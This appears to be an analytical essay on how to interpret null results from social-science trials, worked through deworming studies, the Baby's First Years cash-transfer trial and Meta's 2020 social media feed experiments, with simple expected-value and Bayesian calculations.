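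The third study, Ozier's *Exploiting Externalities to Estimate the Long-Term Effects of Early Childhood Deworming*, looked for spillovers to babies. It compared Kenyan children born in the same year, some of whom had spent their first year in communities where schools were already deworming pupils and others where deworming had not yet started. Ten years later, the first group was ahead on cognitive tests by the equivalent of 0.5 to 0.8 years of schooling, though no taller. On a test of reasoning with patterns, the gain was 0.22 SD. An early draft of the ten-year follow-up reported a difference of −0.01 SD on a similar test for pupils who had been offered the drug themselves. It is unclear why untreated babies would benefit so much when treated pupils did not, though babies' brains may be more sensitive to infection.

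Jullien and colleagues' most serious objection is that nobody knows how deworming could have had these effects. The treated Kenyan pupils were no taller or heavier for their height ten years later, and none of the eight repeated-dose trials that tested cognition found a consistent benefit. The most likely mechanism is school attendance. Treated pupils were enrolled for about 0.3 more years, but they were also 6 percentage points more likely to have repeated a grade, so some of the extra time did not advance them to a higher grade.

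The comparison group, Group 3, got free treatment from 2001, so the study measures only the effect of starting earlier. Jullien and colleagues doubt that a head start of 2.4 years could matter so much. A defender can reply that a comparison with children who were never dewormed would have shown a larger effect. Both arguments are speculative, because the trial had no such group.

There are also fewer independent judgements than papers. Miguel and Kremer worked on the Kenyan trial, the 20-year follow-up and the favourable review, and Kremer was once on the board of a deworming charity. Paul Garner worked on both the Cochrane review and the critical appraisal of the long-run studies. Outside evidence does not settle the matter. *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, a separate review, describes the economic case based on attendance as "not proven". Research on a campaign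 against hookworm in the American South in the 1910s found large gains in schooling and income, but a reanalysis reached different conclusions.

### Paying for a treatment that probably does little

A funder can support deworming without believing that it probably works. Hamory and colleagues calculate that the programme would earn a 10% annual return, about the real interest rate in Kenya, if it raised earnings by $7.99 a year between 10 and 25 years after treatment. Their estimate of the gain is $80. Suppose a funder believes there is a chance p that the true gain is $80, and that otherwise it is zero. Then

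expected gain = p × $80

which exceeds $7.99 whenever p is above 10%.

The study's figures imply a cost per child of about $26 in today's value and a benefit of about $256 if the programme works. With a 20% chance of success, the expected benefit is $51, about twice the cost, even though the most likely outcome is no benefit. The 10% threshold is cautious in one respect, because most of the $26 is for extra teachers, whom a government would need only if deworming kept children in school longer.

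This reasoning has a weakness in the $80, which comes from a study with a standard error of $76. An estimate that uncertain could easily be several times too high, and researchers and charities are more likely to draw attention to a programme after a lucky result than after an unlucky one. A careful funder would therefore combine the estimate with what seemed plausible beforehand. If the funder's prior is a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, then

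expected gain = $80 × s² ÷ (s² + 76²)

With s at $40, the expected gain is $17 and the programme still looks worth funding. With s at $20, the expected gain is $5, which is too little. The break-even value of s is about $25, or 2% of average earnings in the comparison group. To justify funding the programme, the funder must therefore have thought, before seeing the study, that a 2% effect on adult earnings would be unremarkable for two or three years of deworming. People will disagree about whether that is reasonable, and the low price of the drug does not settle the question.

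A second objection is that the same calculation would support almost any cheap programme for which someone had once reported a large late benefit. The best reply is that funders should apply the calculation to all such programmes and choose the most promising. They must then count unlikely harms as well as unlikely benefits. The calculation above omits drug resistance and the risk that very young children will choke on tablets, both of which Taylor-Robinson and colleagues mention.

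The Kenyan trial began during severe floods in Busia, a district where over 90% of children had worms, and Hamory and colleagues expect smaller benefits where worms are less common. If the gain is proportional to the share of children infected, it falls from $80 to about $27 where 30% have worms, and the chance of success needed to justify the programme rises from 10% to 30%. If infections there are also lighter, the required chance is higher still. A funder who supports deworming in a district like Busia could reasonably decline to fund it in many places where the WHO recommends mass treatment.

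Evidence could change the funder's mind, but gathering it would take years. For someone who starts at 20%, a non-significant result from a study with 60% power to detect a gain of $80 would lower the chance to just under 10%. Such a study would need about 330 schools, more than four times as many as the Kenyan trial, and another 20 years. Detecting a gain near the break-even figure would take far more schools, and *Deworming and Development*, which argues for the programme on economic grounds, accepts that trials able to detect gains of a fraction of a percent may be prohibitively large. A new trial of attendance, with unannounced visits and present-day levels of infection, could report within two years. If its estimate were precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain in attendance, supporters would lose their most plausible explanation of how the drug could raise adult earnings.

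## Telling a fair objection from an excuse

Supporters of mass deworming have an answer to most of the disappointing results, and several of their answers are good. But a determined defender can always find an answer. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to all our beliefs. Researchers cannot test the idea behind a programme by itself. They expect a benefit if the idea is right, staff deliver the programme properly, the measures can detect the change, and the measurement comes at the right time. If they see no benefit, at least one of these four conditions has failed, but researchers cannot tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

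Quine advised scientists to prefer simple revisions that disturb as few of their other beliefs as possible, according to Rational Realm, a philosophy website. This advice tends to favour a programme's defenders, because doubting one questionnaire is much less disruptive than doubting that money helps children. Other philosophers went further, holding that scientists can reasonably keep any theory, whatever the evidence. Laudan (1990) attacks that view in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. A defender can always maintain that a programme works without contradicting herself, but she may have no good reason to.

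How much blame the idea deserves depends on how good the test was. Suppose the idea has a 60% chance of being right, and there is a separate 90% chance that delivery, measures and timing were all adequate. A benefit then has a 54% chance of appearing. If a large trial clearly finds none, the chance that the idea is right falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ 0.46 = 13%

If there was only a 50% chance that the other conditions were adequate, the probability that the defender's claim is true falls to (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.7, or 43%. She therefore has a real argument if she doubted the test beforehand. But such doubts are easy to find after a disappointing result.

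### Repairs that can fail

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory's central claims by changing the assumptions around them. He judged such a repair by whether it led to new predictions, and whether any of them came true. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. The Vulcan repair was wrong, but it was fair because astronomers could look for the planet.

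Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, thought his own field seldom took this kind of risk. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he complained that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology fade away as people lose interest, without being refuted or confirmed. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he argued that a theory worth repairing should already have made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. The repair should leave the theory's core unchanged, follow from that core and lead to new predictions.

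Few social programmes have a record that would satisfy Meehl, but his rule about repairs is easy to apply. Someone who blames poor delivery for a null result should expect better results where delivery was better. If she won't predict that, or anything else that could turn out false, her objection only protects the programme.

### Baby's First Years

Baby's First Years, a recent American trial, provoked nearly every kind of objection. It recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line, shortly after they gave birth in 2018 or 2019, in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and the Twin Cities. The researchers randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20 a month, with no conditions. They first promised the money for 40 months and later extended the payments to 76 months.

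*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at age four. The estimates below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the children whose mothers received $333 a month did better. The intervals are based on the published standard errors.

| Outcome at age four | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
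| Vocabulary | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Executive function (such as switching between rules) | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.21 |
| Fewer behaviour problems | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.12 |
| High-frequency brain activity | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.24 |
| Reasoning with patterns | −0.09 | −0.24 to 0.05 |
| Early literacy | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.11 |

The researchers had expected effects of at least 0.20 SD. Four of the six intervals exclude an effect that large, and the one for executive function barely includes it. The five measures other than brain activity have an average effect of −0.02 SD, with an interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.07 given the published correlations between them. This is a null result for anyone who wanted a general gain of 0.10 SD in early skills and behaviour, but the result for brain activity is inconclusive.

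Poor delivery is not a plausible excuse here, because after three years all but five families had withdrawn some of the money. Missing data are a more serious concern. About 95% of eligible families in the $333 group provided some data at age four, compared with 88% in the $20 group. Noble and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways and the results hardly changed, but they concede that they could not rule out unmeasured differences.

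An earlier result from the same trial had a much warmer reception. In 2022 the researchers reported more high-frequency brain activity in one-year-olds whose mothers received the larger payments. They had recordings from only 435 children, and wrote that the money "may change infant brain activity". Some coverage was less careful. *Babies get brain boosts when their low income parents receive monthly cash* (Lucas, 2022) described a direct impact on brain development, and the JTG Foundation's *Unconditional monthly cash benefits for new mothers linked to improved child development* presented a measure of brain activity as a benefit for the child.

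The researchers predicted from the first-year finding that gamma, a kind of fast brain activity, would be higher at the front of the brain at age four. The estimated effect was −0.09 SD and not significant. The main brain measure had almost no correlation with children's vocabulary, executive function or behaviour at that age, although some individual frequency bands did correlate with them. That 2022 finding was therefore weak evidence that the money would improve children's abilities.

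### The objections and the replies

Noble and colleagues raised most of the objections that supporters of cash payments later made, and gave the evidence on both sides. One objection is that the payments were too small. They equalled about 18% of the average mother's income at the start, and inflation then cut their purchasing power by about 18%. When the children were four, 91% of the families still had incomes below twice the poverty line. However, the payments were as large as the tax credits and welfare payments that appeared to raise school achievement in earlier studies.

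The pandemic is another possible explanation for the null result. It covered roughly the period between the children's first and third birthdays, and brought isolation, lost work and substantial government aid to both groups. In 2021 the mothers were eligible for about $15,000 in tax credits and relief payments, about twice as much as in 2020. The New Republic's *Cash Payments Were Never Meant to Be a Cure-All for Poor Americans* argues that this aid probably weakened the effect of the extra $313 a month. If it did, the payments should have made more difference before and after the pandemic than during it. Noble and colleagues found no such pattern in what parents spent on their children, the time they gave them, or mothers' reports of the children's health and development.

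A third objection is that four years is too soon, since some programmes have had benefits that appeared only much later. The researchers theorised that money would help by leading parents to invest more in their children and by reducing parents' stress. Magnuson, in *What recent findings from the Baby's First Years study reveals*, reports that mothers in the $333 group spent about $68 a month more on things for their children, such as books and toys, and more time reading and playing with them. These mothers did not report less hardship or distress. A later benefit is still possible, but the case for it has to rest mainly on the extra spending and time.

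Kathryn Edwards, a labour economist, told The New Republic that the trial was "not a policy evaluation", because its purpose was to find out how money affects family life. She is partly right, since a national child allowance would also reach older children and might change how employers, landlords and relatives behave. But Magnuson explains that the researchers chose $333 partly because it was similar to what families might get from existing government programmes, and partly because earlier research suggested it would raise achievement. A trial with those aims is relevant to policy, even if it does not settle the policy question.

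In *Despite Misleading Reporting, Guaranteed Income Programs Help Families*, Burnside, who writes for the anti-poverty group CLASP, objects to the measures themselves. Burnside calls testing the brains of poor children "tokenizing" and wants researchers to give equal weight to what mothers say in interviews, such as that they could buy a birthday cake. These are good reasons to value the money, but not to think it improved the children's language.

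Sceptics also offered an explanation. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, argues in *It's Not Surprising That No-Strings Attached Cash Didn't Help Kids* (2025) that money helps children most when parents have to work to receive it. Its main evidence is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes only to working families and which several studies have found raises children's achievement. The trial's result fits this explanation but cannot confirm it, because no group had to work to receive the money.

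### Results published since

Other results from age four have been mixed. *In Research Digest* (Family Perspective, 2026) summarises a paper in *JAMA Pediatrics* that found no improvement in mothers' mental health, mothers' or children's body mass index, or mothers' reports of their children's health. In September 2026 the researchers reported that children in the $333 group seemed to be ageing slightly more slowly, judging by chemical marks on the DNA in their saliva. *Scientists Gave Cash to Low-Income Moms, And It Altered Their Babies' Aging* (Dockrill, 2026) reports a difference of 0.17 SD, but no clear benefit in a related marker of cognitive ability or in the mothers' own ageing.

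The saliva samples that showed slower biological ageing came from the same children, at about the same age, as the tests that gave the disappointing results of 2025. The new finding therefore adds an outcome without altering the old ones. VICE's *Scientists Discover That Money Can Literally Make You Age Slower. Here's How* overstated the change when it recalled the 2025 results and told readers that "things have changed since then." DUPRI's *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, an announcement from Duke University's population research institute, still reports no difference on other measures of health, cognition or behaviour. Sperber Knott (2026), in *Associations Among Early Adversity, Child Epigenetics, And Behavioral and Cognitive Development*, found that this kind of ageing was not a reliable sign of young children's current abilities or behaviour. It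 may matter for their health as adults, but nobody knows whether the difference will last.

The brain recordings show researchers revising a hypothesis after a null result. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan, 2026) reports no difference at age four on the registered main outcomes, but an exploratory analysis found more activity in the slower alpha band. According to the trial's published plans, *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), the researchers predicted in July 2025 that alpha would make up a larger share of total brain activity in the $333 group at ages six and eight. At six its share was no larger, although its absolute amount was higher, as it had been at one and four.

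They now argue that the absolute amount of alpha activity is a better measure than its share of the total. Theta activity was also higher in the $333 group, which raises the total and makes alpha's share look smaller. This is a sensible technical point, but the theta result was the opposite of what they had predicted. They had also switched to one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. That reduces the minimum detectable effect from 0.20 to 0.18 SD but misses effects in the opposite direction, so at age eight they will report two-tailed tests as well. They have kept their registered outcomes and published their new expectations in advance, so the revised argument can fail, as Lakatos required. Even a success, though, would be evidence about brain activity and not about how well children read.

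### How people react to null results

In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Felix Chopra and colleagues showed economists descriptions of studies that differed only in whether the result was large and statistically significant or close to zero. The economists rated the studies with null results as less publishable, less important and lower in quality. They also thought the null estimates were less precise, although the precision was the same. Journal editors responded much as doctoral students did.

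In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested officials, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants changed their minds more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain it was. The first habit can inflate estimates over time. Suppose trials of a programme report 0.20 SD and zero equally often, and an official moves 60% of the way towards good news but only 40% of the way towards bad news. The official's estimate will settle around 0.12 SD, above the true average of 0.10.

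Both of these biases help programmes survive. In a piece published by FHI 360, an international development organisation, an evaluator similarly complained that researchers readily conclude that something works after a positive result but make "excuses" after a null one. The opposite bias helps critics. Fitzgerald found that economists often turn imprecise estimates into flat claims of no effect, which the data do not support. Nobody seems to have measured which bias does more damage, so neither side can assume that its own instincts are neutral.

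### Four questions to ask of an objection

An objection is more credible if someone made it before the result, because every trial has many possible flaws and a defender can pick the most convenient one after a disappointment. By this standard, the small size of the payments is a weak excuse, because the researchers chose the amount believing it was large enough. They could not have foreseen the pandemic in 2018, but in a plan dated December 2022, after the main relief payments, they still wrote that this much money was associated with effects of around 0.20 SD. AEI's objection is stronger because its author told the Senate in 2022 that aid which does not encourage work seemed less reliable at improving children's long-run outcomes, although that prediction was vague and not about four-year-olds.

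One test is whether the same person would raise the objection against a positive result. Anyone who thinks $333 a month was too little, or four years too short, should have been very doubtful about a brain finding after one year of the same payments. Burnside objects that the trial took place during the pandemic, but supports the claim that cash works with CLASP's own survey of families who received monthly tax credits in 2021, which had no comparison group. Burnside also accepts a rise in employment among mothers in a Mississippi programme, although it was measured only against their own earlier employment. AEI is more even-handed about the pandemic, calling it a major caveat even though the result suits its argument. It is less demanding of the evidence on the Earned Income Tax Credit, relying on studies that did not randomly assign families and cannot separate the effect of money from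 the effect of work.

*How large an effect could the flaw have hidden?* Supporters rarely give a figure, but one can be estimated for the pandemic. Suppose the effect on children depends on the percentage by which the payments raise family income. Average income at the start was about $22,000, so an extra $3,756 a year was a rise of 17%. If every year had been like 2021, with aid adding a further $7,500 to income, the rise would have been about 13%, and an expected effect of 0.20 SD would have shrunk to 0.15. That is still twice the top of the interval around the average effect on skills and behaviour. The pandemic could have hidden a larger effect only through something other than the aid, such as closed nurseries or isolation.

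The same can be done for the size of the payments. If gains are proportional to money, an effect of at most 0.07 SD from $313 a month implies at most about 0.22 SD from $1,000 a month. That gain might be worthwhile, but it would cost $12,000 a year per family. A supporter who expects a larger gain has to believe that money does little below some threshold. Sceptics should also estimate the size of the effects they predict. AEI warns that an unconditional allowance "could very well hurt kids' development" if it replaced the present tax credit, but does not estimate by how much.

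*What finding would make supporters drop the objection?* A trial of much larger payments would test the idea of a threshold, and repeating the trial in ordinary times would test the pandemic explanation. The researchers' forthcoming results on reading, mathematics and behaviour at ages six and eight will partly test the claim that four years is too soon. If supporters then say that eight is also too soon, without having named a later age, the objection will have become an excuse. The New Republic also suggests that the payments may have made meaningful differences that "simply can't be measured". No result could count against that suggestion, so it can't count in favour of the payments either. A trial could test AEI's explanation by offering some families money on condition that they work and others the same amount without the condition. AEI calls for more trials as rigorous as this one but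 doesn't say which result would change its mind.

An objection that does badly on all four questions may still be true. The payments may have been too small, regardless of who says so or when they first said it. The questions help readers decide how much weight to give an objection before anyone has tested it.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome often depends on who has to make the case. AEI puts the burden on supporters of a child allowance, because they want to replace a tax credit that probably helps children with a policy without such a record. This rule is reasonable for new programmes, but it can give strange results. In 2021 the United States paid a child allowance of up to $3,600 a year per child whether or not parents worked, and the Senate came one vote short of extending it. When the allowance expired at the end of the year, it went from a running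 programme to a proposal, so under this rule its supporters had to make the case for it, even though the evidence about its effects on children had not changed.

The better reason to treat the two differently is that starting and stopping both cost money. Suppose a programme costs $100 per child and brings benefits worth $200 if it works. Without other costs, it is worth having if the chance that it works is above 50%. Add $20 per child for setting it up, and a government should start it only if

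chance of working × $200 > $100 + $20

which means a chance above 60%. If closing it would cost $20 per child, in redundancy payments, disrupted families and lost expertise, the government should keep it as long as the chance is above 40%. Between 40% and 60%, it should keep the programme if it has it and not start it if it doesn't.

The gap between the two thresholds depends on those costs, not on how long the programme has existed or how popular it is. If a programme began with a 50% chance of working, a non-significant result from a trial with 80% power lowers that chance far below both thresholds. Its defenders should then have to say which assumption failed, and agree on a test and a date. If the trial had only 30% power, the chance stays just above 40%, and the burden of proof stays with those who want to close the programme.

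People proposing a new programme can rule out many excuses in advance. FHI 360's evaluator recommends finding out what families want, running the programme on a small scale to see whether people use it, and only then paying for a trial large enough to detect a meaningful effect. A government that skips these steps will probably pay for a null result that is hard to interpret. In one Afghan trial, researchers added libraries and adult reading groups to village schooling and found no benefit, but only about 35% of respondents in those villages reported having them. A cheap pilot could have revealed this before the trial.

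Cash differs from most programmes because recipients still benefit from the money if the hoped-for effect does not appear. A mother who receives $333 can spend it on food or clothes. Someone who supports an allowance because poor families need money has to show that it reaches them and does little harm, and the Baby's First Years trial is reassuring on the first point. Someone who supports it because it will improve children's language or behaviour by the age of four has to show much more, and so far the trial is strong evidence against them. Supporters may switch from the second argument to the first, but they should say so. Defenders of a work requirement also need evidence, because the requirement withholds money from some of the poorest families and the trial did not test whether that helps their children.

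## Null results from experiments on social media algorithms

Most social media platforms use a ranking algorithm to choose and order the posts each user sees, favouring those the user seems likely to click on, like or share. Hostile and partisan posts tend to attract reactions, so critics suspect that the algorithms have made politics angrier. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let academic researchers test this by altering the feeds of users who consented. In July 2023 the researchers reported that three large changes to the feed had made no detectable difference to participants' political attitudes.

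Affective polarisation, which means liking one's own party and disliking the other, was the attitude that drew most attention. Researchers usually measure it by asking survey respondents to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the difference.

### Three changes to the feed

The experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In each, the researchers changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group and compared them with users who kept the normal feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Many of the same researchers removed reshared posts in a second experiment. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ranked all content lower if it came from friends,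 groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning.

All three experiments changed what people saw. The figures below are for Facebook, and those for the first two come from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Change | Effect on what users saw |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Political content up 15%, content from untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43% |
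| No reshared posts | Political news down by more than half, content from untrustworthy sources down 31% |
| Less from like-minded sources | Share of the feed from such sources 36%, against 54% in the comparison group |

The chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by about a fifth. Removing reshared posts left people knowing less about the news, because much of it had reached them through reshares. But none of the changes detectably altered affective polarisation or the other main political attitudes.

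Nyhan and colleagues give the fullest account of their result's precision. They had 23,377 participants and eight main attitude measures. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and equivalence tests ruled out effects larger than about 0.1 SD. The eighth measured how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. Its estimate was 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111, which suggests that people who saw less from their own side made slightly more partisan choices. The minimum detectable effect for affective polarisation was 0.019 SD, about half what it would have been with the same number of people but no adjustment for earlier survey answers. If an effect of 0.1 SD is too small to matter, most of these are null results in the strict sense.

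### What Meta said about them

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarisation. He also wrote that the questions were not fully settled. The press was less careful. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* quotes a Politico headline, "Facebook doesn't make people more partisan", and Just Security's *The Meta Studies* criticises coverage for often echoing Meta's position.

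According to CJR, a magazine about journalism, some of the researchers told the Wall Street Journal that Meta was overstating or mischaracterising some of the findings. Officials at the journal *Science* agreed. So did Michael Wagner, an academic who had observed the project independently and whom Clegg had quoted in support. Meta also asked *Science* to add a question mark to the headline of its coverage, "Wired to Split", and the journal said it considered its presentation fair.

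The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had been around for many years, or that people get information from many other places. Only the last explanation would support Clegg's reading, because if the experiment was too short or came too late, the feed could still have helped to polarise its users.

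Meta's involvement is a weaker reason for doubt. The company paid about $20 million towards the project, but it did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes Wagner's judgement that the studies were rigorous but that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. This criticism applies more to the choice of research questions than to the findings.

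### A comparison condition that moved

The comparison group kept Facebook's normal feed, but that feed changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these changes. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

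Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% from 3 November until the experiment ended, and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less than the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, but it suggests that the emergency changes account for only part of the difference.

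The effect on attitudes is harder to estimate. If the emergency feed was calmer than the usual one, moving users off it would have made less difference than moving them off the usual feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the change in the comparison feed during the study affects the study's validity as well as its conclusion. But random assignment still made the groups alike, and both were studied over the same weeks, so the result holds as a comparison with the feed Facebook was running at the time. The emergency changes mainly limit how far the result generalises. Guess and colleagues also suggested that algorithms may not be the root cause of rising polarisation, and that claim depends on how the feed normally works.

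*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company under study could adjust its feed to improve its image, since platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans in advance.

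### From six weeks to forty years

Shortly after the papers appeared, the economist Tom Cunningham compared their estimates with the national trend. The three experiments put the effect on affective polarisation within about 0.03 SD of zero. Between 1978 and 2020, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD, as the average gap between people's ratings of the two parties grew from around 25 points to 50. The experimental estimates are far smaller than the national rise, but they measure the effect of a partial change to one person's feed after an average of about six weeks.

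Spread evenly over 40 years, the national rise in polarisation is 0.0275 SD a year, or about 0.003 SD in six weeks. If the feed had caused the entire rise, and the experiment had completely stopped the feed's influence on the treated users, they would have been only 0.003 SD less polarised than the comparison group after six weeks. Even with the precision Nyhan and colleagues report for their sample, detecting that difference would take about 700,000 participants, or 30 times as many as they had.

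Whether small effects add up to a large one depends on how long they last. If each year of exposure adds *a*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one year to the next, then

total after *n* years = *a* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

or simply *n* × *a* if nothing fades. With 0.03 SD added each year for 15 years, the total is 0.45 SD if nothing fades, 0.24 SD if a tenth fades each year and 0.06 SD if half does. Nyhan and colleagues note that information often has small and temporary effects on opinions, which favours the lower figures. However, a three-month experiment cannot measure how much of an effect survives for years.

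The experiments also changed only part of what people saw, left their friends' feeds alone, and took place after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. To allow for these differences, Cunningham guessed that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. If the measured effect were at the 0.03 SD limit, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or a quarter to a half of the national rise. He also wrote that the results were consistent with social media having caused the whole rise. That would require a multiplier of about 37, which is possible only if effects build up more than his guess allows.

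The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether these changes would make users less polarised during one election campaign, but they are inconclusive about whether social media helped to polarise the country. Cunningham doubts that it was the main cause, based on other evidence that supports Meta's position better than the experiments Meta funded. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, and other countries with similar technology show no consistent rise.

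### What individual randomisation leaves out

A longer experiment of the same kind would still miss part of the effect. What a user sees depends on how the platform ranks her feed and also on what other people post, which in turn depends on their feeds. In the simplest case

effect of changing the whole platform = effect of a user's own feed + effect of everyone else's feeds

An experiment on a small share of users hardly alters everyone else's feeds, so it misses the effect that changing those feeds would have. Suppose a change to a user's own feed lowers her polarisation by 0.02 SD, and the same change to everyone else's feeds would lower it by another 0.10 SD. The experiment will find a reduction of about 0.02 SD however many people take part, while changing the whole platform would reduce her polarisation by 0.12 SD.

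Friends are one source of such spillovers, which also complicated the deworming trials. Iyer notes that users with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. A friend who finds an angry article through the algorithm can share it with someone whose feed is chronological. Publishers and politicians are another source, because they write for the feed that most people have. A newspaper won't change its headlines just because some thousands of readers see posts in a different order.

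Effects through friends can be much larger than direct ones. In a 2010 experiment covering 61 million Facebook users, researchers randomly chose which users saw messages encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a later paper by the same team, reports that the messages directly led about 60,000 people to vote and led another 280,000 to vote through their friends. The researchers estimated the effect through friends by comparing friends of users who had received the message with friends of users who had not. So researchers can measure some of these effects if they plan to. Voting is simpler than hostility between parties, though, and spillovers can also work against a reform. For example, publishers might respond to a chronological feed by posting all day to stay near the top.

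### Complexity as an explanation and as an excuse

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, generalise these points by comparing social media to a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, but if they raise it at many, the whole grid loses power, including the substations they left alone. In both cases the treated and untreated substations end up the same, so a researcher comparing them would wrongly conclude that demand does not cause blackouts.

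They also argue that removing a cause need not undo its effect, a property called hysteresis. If long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stopped for a week, they would still know the language, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Someone who became hostile to the opposing political party over ten years on Facebook may likewise stay hostile after three months of a different feed. Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical. They acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect.

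One objection is that this reasoning could excuse any null result. When an experiment finds no change in individuals, a critic of social media can say that the harm lies in the system as a whole, or that it happened before anyone measured it. The defender of a failed social programme could say the same about its benefits. A simpler explanation is that the effects are small. Posts about politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes a long tradition of research that finds small media effects.

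Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply their doubts unevenly. They say that individual experiments can mislead about both the size and the direction of an effect. That doubt should apply to positive results too, yet they call it "striking" that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election shifted their votes by an estimated 2.6%, a result that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, they name specific mechanisms and propose research that could prove them wrong, such as assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed. By the tests applied to Baby's First Years, their objection is fair but still needs evidence.

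A platform could collect some of that evidence if it were willing. Suppose a company changed the feed for everyone in 100 of 200 cities, and differences between cities accounted for 1% of the variation in polarisation. The formula used earlier for school trials gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.04 SD, even with unlimited users in each city. The trial would capture effects that pass between friends in the same city, but not changes in how national politicians and newspapers behave. Researchers have to study those changes through comparisons over time or simulations. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates feed changes that reach a growing share of users. In its model, a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but spreads it more evenly among the accounts people already follow. Such a model can show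 how a system-wide effect might arise, but the size of that effect depends on the model's assumptions.

### Later experiments on X and elsewhere

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) has since directly tested the idea that switching an algorithm off does not undo its effects. The researchers paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its ranked or its chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

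Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed them by 0.02 SD, which was not significant. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would sum to zero. Their sum is almost three times its standard error, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also found that people who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept following the same accounts, which could explain the asymmetry.

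This is good evidence that an experiment which only switches an algorithm off can miss the algorithm's earlier effects. It does less to explain Meta's most famous null result, because neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected partisanship or affective polarisation. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the findings complement Meta's rather than contradict them.

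Another experiment on X did change affective polarisation, by targeting hostile posts instead of the whole feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Those who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did (0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Reducing exposure had about as large an effect as increasing it, which weakens the hysteresis argument. However, both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects may be smaller. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

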